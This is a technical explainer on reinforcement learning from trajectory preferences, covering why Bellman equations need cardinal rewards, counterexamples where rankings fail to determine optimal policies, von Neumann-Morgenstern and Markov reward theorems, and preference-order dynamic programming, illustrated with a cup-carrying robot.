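# Reinforcement learning from trajectory preferences when no numerical reward is available

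## What is reinforcement learning from trajectory preferences?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. In its standard form, the agent receives a number, the reward, for every action and tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. In reinforcement learning from trajectory preferences, the agent learns from comparisons instead. It makes complete attempts at a task, a judge picks the better of two attempts, and the agent learns good behaviour from many such choices. The most familiar examples are chatbots, which developers train on people's choices between two replies, though the early work mostly concerned robots, games and medical treatment.

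### The decision problem

The usual mathematical model for a sequence of choices is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a distribution $\mu$ over starting states, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s, a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action.

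A robot has to carry a full cup from the kitchen door to a table. It can go around the furniture, which takes four steps and always works, or cut through a narrow gap between two chairs, which takes two steps but ends in a spill one time in five. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each step, gains 10 for a delivery and loses another 10 for a spill.

A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt, and a segment is a continuous part of one. The return of a trajectory $\tau$ is the sum of its rewards,

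$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t),$$

where a $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$, a quick delivery through the gap has a return of 10 − 2 = 8, a slow delivery 10 − 4 = 6, and a spill −10 − 2 = −12.

A policy is a rule that sets the probability of each action in every state. Because the environment is partly random, a policy determines a probability distribution over trajectories rather than a single trajectory. Decision theorists call such a distribution a lottery.

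| Trajectory | Return | Probability if the robot goes the long way | Probability if the robot takes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick delivery | 8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Slow delivery | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Spill | −12 | 0 | 0.2 |

The value function $V_\pi(s)$ gives the average return for an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. At the kitchen door, the long way has a value of 6 and the gap has a value of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−12) = 4, so the long way is the better policy. Standard algorithms compute these values with the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it.

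That comparison of 6 with 4 relies on two simplifications, as *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) points out. Standard reinforcement learning first replaces each trajectory with a number, then replaces the distribution of those numbers with its average. Without a reward function, the first step is no longer possible, so lotteries have to be compared in another way.

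### Ordinal and cardinal information

Ordinal information identifies which of two things is better. "A quick delivery beats a slow one, and a slow one beats a spill" is ordinal. Cardinal information also measures how much better. The returns 8, 6 and −12 are cardinal, and they imply that the drop from a slow delivery to a spill is nine times the drop from a quick delivery to a slow one. Multiplying all three returns by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change that ratio.

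Much expert judgement is available only in ordinal form. In chess, the example Fürnkranz and colleagues use, annotators mark moves with six symbols from "blunder" to "excellent move", and positions on a similar scale from a decisive advantage for White to a decisive advantage for Black. For White, a position where White "has the upper hand" is clearly preferable to one where White "is better", but the symbols do not specify what share of games White wins from either. In football, a corner is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but the gaps are hard to quantify.

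When there is no natural numerical reward, designers may end up inventing one. In a 2009 simulation of cancer treatment, Zhao and colleagues set the reward for the patient's death at −60, which Fürnkranz and colleagues cite as an example of an arbitrary reward. Death is clearly the worst outcome, but the number chosen for it determines how much risk of death the learned treatment will allow in exchange for other benefits.

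Anyone with numerical ratings of two trajectories can tell which is better, but pairwise preferences alone are not enough to recover numerical ratings, as Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) note in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*.

### Comparing actions, states or trajectories

A labeller, the person or model that makes the comparisons, can compare actions, states or trajectories. An *action preference* is a judgement about two actions in the same state, for example that at the door, going the long way is better than taking the gap. A *state preference* is a judgement about two situations, for example that being halfway along the long route is better than being between the chairs. A *trajectory preference* is a judgement about two attempts, for example that this delivery was better than that one.

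Action preferences are the easiest for the algorithm to use but the hardest for the labeller to give. If the labeller's answers reflect long-term consequences, the agent can take the preferred action in every state and only has to generalise to states that nobody asked about. But to answer well at the kitchen door, the labeller has to know how often the gap leads to a spill and what the robot will do afterwards. The labeller doesn't have to predict this if the answers reflect only an action's immediate effect, but according to Wirth and colleagues such answers are of little use, because each holds in one state only and there is no clear way to trade off a good choice in one state against a bad choice in another.

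State preferences relate distant parts of the state space to each other, so each carries more information. They still require the labeller to foresee what will follow. If they describe only how good a state is in itself, they don't specify whether one visit to the best state is worth more than several visits to a state that is nearly as good. The agent also needs to know the transition probabilities to turn state preferences into a policy. Judgements of an action and of the state it leads to can differ. In chess, for example, an excellent move may be the only one that averts immediate defeat and still lead to a poor position.

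A labeller comparing trajectories doesn't have to forecast anything, because both attempts are over and the labeller can see whether the arm jerked or moved smoothly and whether the tea arrived. Wirth and colleagues describe trajectory preferences as the most widely used and most general kind, and arguably the least demanding for the expert. Formally, a comparison of two actions is a comparison of two one-step trajectories that share a state. A comparison of two states becomes a set of these one-step comparisons, one for each action available in the less preferred state.

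This convenience has costs, and they fall on the algorithm. A verdict on a whole trajectory does not reveal which steps earned it. Nor is the verdict easy to interpret if the two attempts began in different states, since the labeller may have preferred the easier starting point and not the better behaviour; Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm in 2017 that could handle such pairs. (Two chatbot replies to the same prompt avoid this problem.)

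Another, less obvious drawback is that a finished trajectory shows one outcome but not how likely it was. A labeller who watches a quick delivery and a slow one will pick the quick one, and that answer doesn't reflect that going through the gap causes a spill one time in five. Because the agent has to choose between actions whose outcomes are uncertain, the algorithm has to weigh the risks, which an action preference would have left to the labeller.

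### The formal problem

Wirth and colleagues state the problem as a *Markov decision process with preferences*. It keeps the states, actions, starting distribution, transition probabilities and discount factor of an ordinary MDP. In place of the reward function it has a function $\rho$, where $\rho(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)$ is the probability that the labeller, shown trajectories $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, prefers $\tau_1$. It is a probability because labellers make mistakes and contradict themselves. The agent never sees $\rho$ itself. It sees only a finite set of answers,

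$$\zeta = \{\tau_{i1} \succ \tau_{i2}\}_{i = 1, \dots, N}.$$

In some settings, the preferences are collected before learning starts. In others, the agent produces new trajectories as it learns and chooses which pairs to have compared.

Many methods also assume that the labeller always prefers one of the two trajectories, so that $\rho(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = 1 - \rho(\tau_2 \succ \tau_1)$. The framework of Fürnkranz and colleagues allows the labeller to be indifferent between two trajectories or unable to compare them, for example when one course of treatment does better on one medical goal and worse on another. The preferences then form only a partial order, and there may be several policies that no other policy beats.

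The agent's goal is harder to write down than its data. Wirth and colleagues describe it as finding the policy that complies as far as possible with the preferences in $\zeta$. For a single answer $\tau_1 \succ \tau_2$, this naturally means making $\tau_1$ as probable as possible relative to $\tau_2$, by maximising $\Pr_\pi(\tau_1) - \Pr_\pi(\tau_2)$. With several answers, these aims can conflict even if the labeller is perfectly consistent. In the cup example, "slow delivery beats spill" favours the long way, which scores 1 while the gap scores −0.2. "Quick delivery beats slow delivery" favours the gap, which scores 0.8 while the long way scores −1.

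To get a single objective, Wirth and colleagues take a weighted sum of the terms, with one weight for each answer. With equal weights, the gap wins by 0.6 to 0, and it would win by the same margin if the robot were carrying acid. The long way wins only if the comparison involving the spill has more than 1.5 times the weight of the other. Wirth and colleagues note that preferences about high-risk trajectories might deserve extra weight to prevent major accidents, but the methods they surveyed all used equal weights and concentrated their questions on trajectories that were already close to the best. This toy example suggests that magnitudes are hard to get rid of, since removing the reward function here meant expressing them as weights instead.

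In their preliminary 2013 survey, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth and Fürnkranz had identified the same gap in more general terms. They describe the key step as turning a preference between trajectories into a preference between policies. One can define a relation between policies directly, or give every trajectory a numerical utility and rank policies by their expected utility.

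Most current work learns a numerical reward from the preferences and then optimizes it. The first stage fits a reward model, a function with adjustable parameters that assigns a number to each step or to a whole trajectory, so that preferred trajectories tend to get higher totals. The usual tool for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the difference between two trajectories' returns into the probability that one is preferred to the other. The second stage treats the fitted function as the missing reward and solves the resulting MDP with ordinary reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) sets out a generic algorithm in which the two stages alternate. The improved policy generates new trajectories, the labeller compares some of them, and the reward model is updated. One practical advantage is that the reward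 model can score new trajectories without consulting the labeller again. It also doesn't have to match what the labeller values, so long as it leads to the same optimal policy.

### History and names

Before anyone used comparisons, people trained agents in other ways. In TAMER (2009), a person watched the agent and rewarded it directly. In inverse reinforcement learning, an expert demonstrates the task and the algorithm infers a reward function from the demonstration. Both methods require a lot from the person, who in some settings can provide neither rewards nor demonstrations. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) considers swarm robotics, where the desired behaviour belongs to the swarm as a whole. An expert can hardly write a reward for an individual robot or show it what to do, but can still rank two demonstrations of the swarm's behaviour.

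Kaufmann and colleagues trace preference-based reinforcement learning to two papers that appeared independently in 2011. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour and colleagues had a robot demonstrate a policy, asked an expert to rank it against earlier ones, fitted an estimate of policy quality to the rankings, and used the estimate to find the next policy to demonstrate. They tested this method on a single robot in a maze and on two interacting robots. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues instead learned to rank the actions available in each state. The 2012 article by Fürnkranz and colleagues extends that paper and adds the formal framework that starts from preferences between trajectories. *APRIL*, also from 2012, extended the robot work with a rule for choosing which demonstration to show next. With this rule, a couple of dozen rankings were enough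 to learn a competent policy on two small test problems.

In 2013, Wirth and Fürnkranz complained that the field still had no common definition of a preference. The 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues supplied a shared vocabulary and sorted existing algorithms by whether they learn a policy, a model that predicts preferences, or a numerical utility. In the same year, Christiano and colleagues represented the utility with a deep neural network and asked labellers about short segments instead of full trajectories. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, credit this work with extending the approach to harder robotic tasks and Atari video games and with reducing the labeller's effort.

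Researchers next applied this approach to language models, where the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action adds the next word or piece of a word, and a complete reply is a trajectory. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the name "reinforcement learning from human feedback", or RLHF, arose in publications on this work from 2021 and 2022, and originally meant the same as preference-based reinforcement learning, which is learning behaviour from relative judgements.

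Usage has since become inconsistent. Christiano and colleagues called their method preference-based, yet later authors routinely cite their paper as a founding work of RLHF. Some writers reserve "preference-based reinforcement learning" for methods that learn a policy directly from preferences and associate RLHF with reward models and deep networks, although the 2017 survey also includes reward learning among preference-based methods. Kaufmann and colleagues treat RLHF as the broader category. They limit preference-based reinforcement learning to comparisons and rankings, while RLHF also includes numerical scores, corrections, advice about actions and comments in ordinary language. By their definition, a robot that learns from its supervisor's spoken corrections is an example of RLHF but not of preference-based reinforcement learning.

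## Why do the Bellman equations need a numerical reward?

The Bellman optimality equation gives the highest average return, $V^*(s)$, that an agent can achieve from each state $s$:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a}\Big[\, R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big].$$

The agent takes an action $a$, receives the reward $R(s,a)$, and moves to a next state $s'$, whose best value is multiplied by $\gamma$. The next state is random, so the equation averages over the possibilities. The best action is the one with the highest total. Because $V^*$ appears on both sides, dynamic programming algorithms solve the equation by working backwards from the end of the task, or by starting with a guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly.

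For the robot carrying the cup (with $\gamma = 1$), the state just before the last step through the gap has a value of −1 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 5. One step earlier, at the kitchen door, taking the gap is worth −1 + 5 = 4. The first stop on the long route is worth 10 − 3 = 7, so taking the long route from the door is worth −1 + 7 = 6. The value of the state at the door is the maximum of 4 and 6, which is 6.

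This calculation adds rewards over time, averages over chance and takes a maximum over actions. Only the maximum can be found from an order alone. Squaring non-negative numbers keeps their order, so the largest stays the largest, but it can change how their sums and averages compare. For example, 5 + 5 is more than 9 + 0, but 25 + 25 is less than 81 + 0. Similarly, a coin flip between 0 and 10 averages 5, which is less than a certain 6, but after squaring it averages 50, which is more than 36. An agent that knows only the order of rewards therefore has no well-defined totals or averages to take the maximum of.

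### Adding rewards that are only ranked

*Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* (Weng, 2011) gives a small example in which the rewards for single steps have a ranking but no numerical values. In state 1, action $a$ gives a small reward and keeps the agent in state 1. Action $b$ gives a big reward, but half the time it sends the agent to state 2, where the only action gives no reward and leads back to state 1. The discount factor is 0.5.

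Two reward scales can rank the outcomes in the same order and still lead to opposite policies. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for big, small and nothing, always choosing $b$ is worth 3.2 from state 1 and always choosing $a$ is worth 2. With rewards of 10, 9 and 0, $b$ is worth 16 and $a$ is worth 18.

If the largest reward is 1, the lowest is 0 and the middle one is $x$, then choosing $a$ forever is worth $x + x/2 + x/4 + \dots = 2x$ and choosing $b$ forever is worth 1.6, so $a$ is better exactly when $x$ is above 0.8. Since $x$ is 0.5 on the first scale and 0.9 on the second, $b$ is better on the first and $a$ on the second. Even with no chance involved, if $b$ always led to state 2, the best policy would still switch, at $x = 2/3$. Ranking the step rewards does not determine $x$, and the sum depends on $x$. In *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), Weng concludes that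 ordinal rewards cannot be added and proposes counting how often each level occurs instead.

When a labeller ranks whole trajectories, the algorithm does not have to weigh the good steps against the bad ones, because the labeller has already done so. The algorithm still has to average over random outcomes.

### One ranking, two opposite policies

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) gives a counterexample that isolates the averaging step. An agent makes one choice and ends in one of three final states. The labeller always prefers $s_1$ to $s_2$, $s_2$ to $s_3$, and $s_1$ to $s_3$. Action $a$ leads to $s_1$ or $s_3$ with equal probability, and action $b$ always leads to $s_2$.

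| Reward for $s_1$ | Reward for $s_2$ | Reward for $s_3$ | Value of $a$ | Value of $b$ | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −0.25 | 0 | $b$ |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | $a$ |

Both sets of rewards fit the labeller's answers perfectly. More data won't help, because the labeller has already compared every pair without error and the agent knows the transition probabilities exactly. The better action depends on whether the difference in reward between $s_1$ and $s_2$ is bigger than the difference between $s_2$ and $s_3$, and none of the three comparisons shows which difference is bigger.

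More generally, suppose that $a$ leads to $s_1$ with probability $p$ and otherwise to $s_3$. Then $a$ is better than $b$ exactly when

$$p > \frac{r(s_2) - r(s_3)}{r(s_1) - r(s_3)}.$$

The right-hand side is the position of the middle outcome on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. In the cup example, a slow delivery sits at (6 + 12) / (8 + 12) = 0.9. Taking the gap gives a quick delivery with probability only 0.8, so the robot shouldn't take it. If a spill had a total return of −1 instead of −12, the ranking of the outcomes would be the same, but a slow delivery would sit at about 0.78 and the robot should take the gap.

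*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) contains a similar example, in which a safe action brings 0 and a risky one brings either a prize or a loss of 10, with equal probability. The risky action is better on average if the prize is 11 and worse if it is 9. But a labeller who compares outcomes will rank the prize first, the safe result second and the loss third for any positive prize.

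Both examples depend on the labeller being too reliable. If labellers made more mistakes on close pairs than on distant ones, their error rates would give some information about the size of the gaps. Extracting it would require knowing the link function, the curve that relates gap size to error rate. Wang and colleagues assume a link function for their positive results and use the counterexample to explain why they need one.

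### When a ranking is enough

If the transitions are deterministic and every attempt starts in the same state, a policy without random choices produces the same trajectory every time. A policy with random choices can produce several trajectories, but their average value can't exceed the value of the best one. A policy that always produces the top-ranked trajectory is therefore optimal under any numerical values that preserve the ranking.

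This holds for complete trajectories but not for short segments. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* describes a deterministic task in which the agent can leave directly, in one step with a larger penalty, or take a detour of two ordinary steps. Suppose an ordinary step has a penalty of 1. If the direct exit has a penalty of 3, the detour is better, and if it has a penalty of 1.5, the direct exit is better. In both cases, a labeller who compares single steps will report that the direct exit is worse than an ordinary step and that all ordinary steps are equally good, so these labels can't determine which route is better. Longer segments don't solve the problem in general, because a longer detour recreates it for any fixed segment length.

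The deterministic exception seems to apply to language models, because adding a word to a text has only one possible result. Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to rank replies correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward will do. This is correct when the reward model is used to choose among finished replies to one prompt, since a ranking is enough to pick the best one. The argument is less convincing for training, for two reasons.

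Developers usually keep the trained model close to a reference policy, the model they started from. The trained model then still chooses its words at random, and the size of the reward differences determines how far its probabilities move. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) works through a case in which one reply is very good and another is marginally better. Training on the raw reward raises the probability of the better reply relative to the other by a factor of about 10. If the reward is first transformed to flatten the top of the scale without changing the ranking of replies, the factor is only 1.01.

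The other reason is that a model answers many prompts, and training may not be able to make it best at all of them. The prompt acts as a random starting state, and a model's overall quality is an average over prompts. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one of them, an improvement worth 100 on the paper's scale, while model B makes small improvements worth 0.2 each on the other two. B wins two of the three comparisons even though A is far better on average. The paper proves that no algorithm given only ordinal comparisons of replies can pick the most preferred model from every possible set of feasible models.

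The problem would disappear if a model could give the best reply to every prompt, because it would never have to do worse on one prompt to do better on another. In practice, such trade-offs seem to occur. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a training run that used comparisons. The average fit to the labellers' choices improved, but for 27% of the examples the fit was worse at the end than at the start.

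### Which changes to the reward are harmless

A positive affine transformation multiplies a scale by a positive number and adds a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Weng (2012) proves that replacing a reward $R$ with $\lambda R + c$, where $\lambda > 0$, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The factor $\lambda$ multiplies the value of every policy. If all trajectories have the same length, the constant adds the same amount to every value, which is $c/(1-\gamma)$ when the task goes on forever.

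As Weng notes, the result no longer holds if the MDP has an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and where it takes no further actions, because the constant is then added fewer times on shorter trajectories. Suppose 3 is subtracted from the reward for each of the robot's steps, so that it loses 4 points per step instead of 1. The long way falls from 6 to −6 and the gap only from 4 to −2, so the robot now prefers the gap. Yet a quick delivery, at 2, still ranks above a slow one, at −6, which still ranks above a spill, at −18.

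This matters for learning from comparisons because labellers often see two segments of equal length. Adding a constant to every step raises both totals equally, so the comparisons can't reveal it and the fitted reward may contain any constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a remedy in which the task continues after its end, with the agent staying in the final state and receiving a reward of 0 at every further step. This gives the reward scale a fixed point, so a step can be better or worse than having finished. Many experimenters avoid the issue by making all attempts equally long, and the paper suggests they may do so partly because they got poor results otherwise.

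In tasks where Weng's result holds, one can set the highest reward to 1 and the lowest to 0. If there are only two reward levels, this fixes both values, so nobody has to elicit them. The best policy is then the one that obtains the higher reward most often, with a discount for delay. Similarly, if complete trajectories either succeed or fail, the agent should maximise the probability of success, and it needs to know only which outcome counts as success. With three levels, one value remains undetermined, and with $n$ levels, $n - 2$ values do. Weng warns about problems with "more than three" different rewards, but the best policy already depends on $x$ in the 2011 example, which has three.

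Where step rewards add up, comparisons of sequences can measure the middle level, just as chance outcomes can. If a labeller judges by undiscounted totals and prefers four good steps to three excellent ones and a worthless one, then a good step is worth more to them than three quarters of an excellent one. Weng and Zanuttini (2013) use such questions about sequences of rewards in *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*. Their algorithm keeps track of all reward functions that fit the answers so far and consults a tutor only when it needs to. The method can't help with the three final states of Wang and colleagues, because each of those occurs only once, at the end, and is never added to another.

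Some changes that are not affine are also harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, determine exactly which changes keep the ranking of all policies, for rewards that may depend on the state, the action and the next state. These are multiplication by a positive number, *potential shaping* and *redistribution*. Potential shaping assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a long discounted trajectory these additions cancel, except for $-\Phi$ of the starting state, which no policy can influence. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of potential shaping. Redistribution changes the rewards for the possible results of an action but keeps their average the same.

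Redistributing reward can change how trajectories rank without changing the value of any policy. In the cup example, the end of the gap brings 10 for a delivery or −10 for a spill, which averages 6. Suppose that the robot receives 6 in either case. The gap is still worth 4 and the long way 6, and every other policy keeps its value too. But a quick delivery and a spill now both have a return of 4, which ranks them below a slow delivery. The two reward functions in the table above differ in another way, since they rank every outcome the same but have different best policies. Ranking trajectories is a different task from ranking policies, and labellers usually rank trajectories.

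### Numbers from choices between lotteries

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that an order can produce numbers after all, as long as it is an order over lotteries. Write $A \succsim B$ if the labeller likes lottery $A$ at least as much as lottery $B$, and $A \sim B$ if the labeller is indifferent. Write $pA + (1-p)B$ for the lottery that runs $A$ with probability $p$ and $B$ otherwise. The theorem has four axioms, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state as follows:

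- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$, or both.
- *Transitivity*: if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$.
- *Independence*: $A \succsim B$ if and only if $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$, for every lottery $C$ and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1.
- *Continuity*: if $A \succsim B \succsim C$, there is some $p$ for which $pA + (1-p)C \sim B$.

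An order satisfies all four if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that $A \succsim B$ exactly when $u(A) \geq u(B)$, and such that the utility of a lottery is the average utility of its outcomes,

$$u\Big(\sum_i p_i \tau_i\Big) = \sum_i p_i\, u(\tau_i).$$

The function is unique up to positive affine transformation.

Independence justifies the averaging. If the labeller prefers a slow delivery to a spill, they must also prefer a coin flip between a slow and a quick delivery to a coin flip between a spill and a quick delivery, because the two gambles differ only in the part about which the labeller has a clear preference. Continuity supplies the magnitudes by requiring a break-even point at which the labeller is indifferent between a certain slow delivery and a gamble between a quick delivery and a spill. For a labeller whose utilities match the returns of 8, 6 and −12, the break-even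 probability of a quick delivery is 0.9. This is the slow delivery's position on a scale from worst (0) to best (1), which the ranking did not determine.

Bowling and colleagues show that any statement about relative magnitudes is a statement about lotteries in disguise. Suppose that $A$ is better than $B$ by $\alpha$ times as much as $C$ is better than $D$. In utilities, $u(A) - u(B) = \alpha\,(u(C) - u(D))$. Moving the negative terms to the other side and dividing by $1 + \alpha$ turns this into an indifference between two mixtures:

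$$\tfrac{1}{1+\alpha}A + \tfrac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}D \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\alpha}B + \tfrac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}C.$$

In the cup example, the drop from a slow delivery to a spill is nine times the drop from a quick delivery to a slow one, so $\alpha = 9$. By the formula, a guaranteed slow delivery is then as good as a gamble that gives a quick delivery with probability 0.9 and a spill with probability 0.1. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, make the related point that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it represents.

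Labellers rarely answer questions of this kind. They compare finished trajectories, each of which is a lottery with a single outcome. The same mismatch appears in theoretical work on language models. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to justify adding up different people's utilities. The theorem presupposes utilities over lotteries, but the paper's utilities cover only outcomes that are certain, as it acknowledges in a footnote.

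A labeller could in principle answer questions about lotteries. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that sorts the outcomes and then finds each one's break-even probability by binary search. Seven questions can place one outcome to within a hundredth of the distance between the worst and best outcomes. But the labeller would have to judge gambles with stated odds, and psychologists have documented many ways people's choices depart from von Neumann and Morgenstern's model.

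A less direct option is to have labellers judge the decision instead of the result. In the example with the prize and the loss of 10, they will favour the risky action when the prize is 11, even if that attempt ended in the loss, and the safe action when the prize is 9, even if the risky attempt won. These answers compare lotteries, and they identify the better policy. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* hypothesizes that people can judge either way, and that training or interface design can affect which they do. The drawback, as with action preferences, is that the labeller has to know the odds.

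People may also have preferences that violate the axioms. A labeller who can't compare two courses of treatment violates completeness. One who won't accept any risk of an acid spill to save the robot two steps violates continuity, because no break-even probability exists. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) construct preferences like this, where any plan with some chance of an unacceptable event is worse than every plan with none. No reward function can represent them, although an optimal policy may still exist. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that human preferences drift over time, which the theorem does not allow for.

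### From a utility per trajectory to a reward per step

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives one number, a utility, for each complete trajectory, but the Bellman equation needs a reward for each step. We can always define a step's reward as the change in utility when that step extends the trajectory, but this reward may depend on everything that happened before, and the agent would need a perfect memory to compute it. Bowling and colleagues therefore looked for the condition under which a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the most recent step, is enough.

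Their condition is a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Let $t$ be a single step, or transition, and let $t \cdot A$ be the lottery $A$ with $t$ placed in front of it. For each $t$ there must be a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries $A$ and $B$,

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A.$$

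By the earlier formula for magnitudes, this means that putting $t$ in front of both $A$ and $B$ multiplies the difference between them by $\gamma(t)$. Suppose $t$ is a minute's wait, and a fair coin decides between a quick delivery and a spill. If $\gamma(t) = 1$, the labeller must not care whether the wait comes before the delivery or before the spill. If $\gamma(t)$ is below 1, the wait shrinks the differences between outcomes that follow it, but it must shrink them all in the same proportion.

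The Markov reward theorem states that an order over lotteries satisfies all five axioms if and only if it has a utility function of the von Neumann-Morgenstern kind for which

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

for every step $t$ and every continuation $h$, with the empty trajectory at utility 0. The main part of the proof is short. The first four axioms provide $u$, and one can shift it so that the empty trajectory has utility 0. Define $r(t)$ as the utility of the trajectory that consists of $t$ alone. Now apply the fifth axiom with $h$ as $A$ and the empty trajectory as $B$. Taking utilities on both sides and multiplying by $1 + \gamma(t)$ gives the equation. Bowling and colleagues have also published a version of the theorem in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs.

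This equation is the Bellman equation for a single trajectory. Averaging it over the ways the task might continue gives the sum over next states, and letting the agent choose its action gives the maximum. Unlike in the standard form, the discount can vary from step to step. The reward $r$ is unique up to a positive factor, but a constant cannot be added to it. The axioms apply to trajectories of different lengths, including the empty one, and adding a constant at each step would change how they compare. Weng's caveat about absorbing states has the same basis.

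Some reasonable goals violate the fifth axiom. Abel and Ho restate a 2021 theorem that every finite environment has at least one division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no Markov reward can reproduce. In one example, an agent passes through two states, and only the policies that choose a different action in each state are acceptable. The right action in one state then depends on what the agent does in the other, but a Markov reward scores each step separately.

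Aversion to risk can have the same effect. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1. If its goal puts enough weight on a steady total, it should choose the opposite of what it got the first time. A policy that depends only on the current state can't do this, because the state doesn't record what the agent got first. Adding that information to the state solves the problem but makes the MDP larger.

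## Can an optimal policy be found from an order alone?

An order over lotteries is enough to find an optimal policy if the order meets a condition on how lotteries mix. An order over trajectories usually isn't enough, because it doesn't determine whether a safe policy is better than a risky one, as in the example with three final states.

A ranking of trajectories is enough to decide between some lotteries. Suppose the kitchen has a second, narrower gap, where the robot makes a quick delivery 70% of the time and otherwise spills. The wider gap, at 80%, is better under any numbers that fit the ranking, because it gives a higher chance of a quick delivery and a lower chance of a spill. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. One lottery dominates another if, for every level of the ranking, it has at least as high a chance of reaching that level or better. Neither the wider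 gap nor the long way dominates the other, because the wider gap is more likely to bring a quick delivery and the long way is more likely to bring at least a slow one. Weng points out that in an MDP with ranked rewards, dominance alone rules out too few policies.

### Dynamic programming with preferences

Planning with an order is much older than preference-based reinforcement learning. *Preference Order Dynamic Programming* (Mitten, 1974) replaced the numerical objective of dynamic programming with preference relations. The decision maker has an order over the ways of continuing from each state. The procedure works backwards as usual, but at each stage it keeps the most preferred continuation instead of the one with the highest value. Mitten pictured a dialogue in which a computer presents the alternatives at each stage and a person picks the best. The intended uses included public projects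 with several aims, for which a simple measure of cost or benefit is inadequate.

Working backwards is safe only if the order is *monotone*, meaning that if one continuation is at least as good as another, it remains so when the same earlier step is put in front of both. Otherwise the procedure may discard a continuation that belongs to the best overall plan. *Multicriteria Finite Dynamic Programming*, a dissertation on problems with several objectives, concludes that the conditions that ensure monotonicity are fairly restrictive in practice.

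In 1975 Sobel extended Mitten's approach to tasks with no final stage. In Sobel's models, an optimal policy exists if and only if some stationary policy, one that follows the same rule at every stage, is optimal. Step-by-step policy improvement also works much as it does with numerical rewards.

Preference orders that suit dynamic programming can often be represented by numbers. Henig (1994) studied shortest-path problems in which each path has several attributes, and reported that under common conditions dynamic programming is valid if and only if a weighted sum of the attributes represents the person's preferences.

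### What an order over lotteries has to satisfy

Colaço Carr and colleagues define a *Direct Preference Process*, which has actions, observations, a fixed number of steps and a single order over lotteries of complete trajectories. Mitten needed a separate order for each state. Both the probability of the next observation and the agent's choices may depend on the whole history so far. A policy is optimal if, at every history that can occur, no other policy offers a better lottery from that point on.

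A complete and transitive order does not guarantee an optimal policy. In one counterexample, restated here for a robot, the robot makes two moves and can beep or stay silent on each. After each move, a fair coin lands heads or tails. The labeller judges a lottery over trajectories by its average number of beeps. More beeps are better if every trajectory in the lottery begins with silence and then heads, and fewer are better otherwise.

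Before the first toss, no policy can guarantee heads, so the best policy never beeps. But once the robot has stayed silent and the coin has landed heads, every trajectory still possible begins this way, and beeping becomes better. No policy is optimal, because it would have to stay silent at that point to be best from the start and beep to be best from there on. This result depends on the strict definition of optimality, which requires a policy to be best from later points as well as from the start. If it only had to be best from the start, never beeping would be optimal, but the labeller would no longer endorse it once the coin had landed heads.

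The missing condition is *consistency*. For all lotteries $A$, $B$ and $C$ and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1,

$$A \succsim B \;\Rightarrow\; pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C.$$

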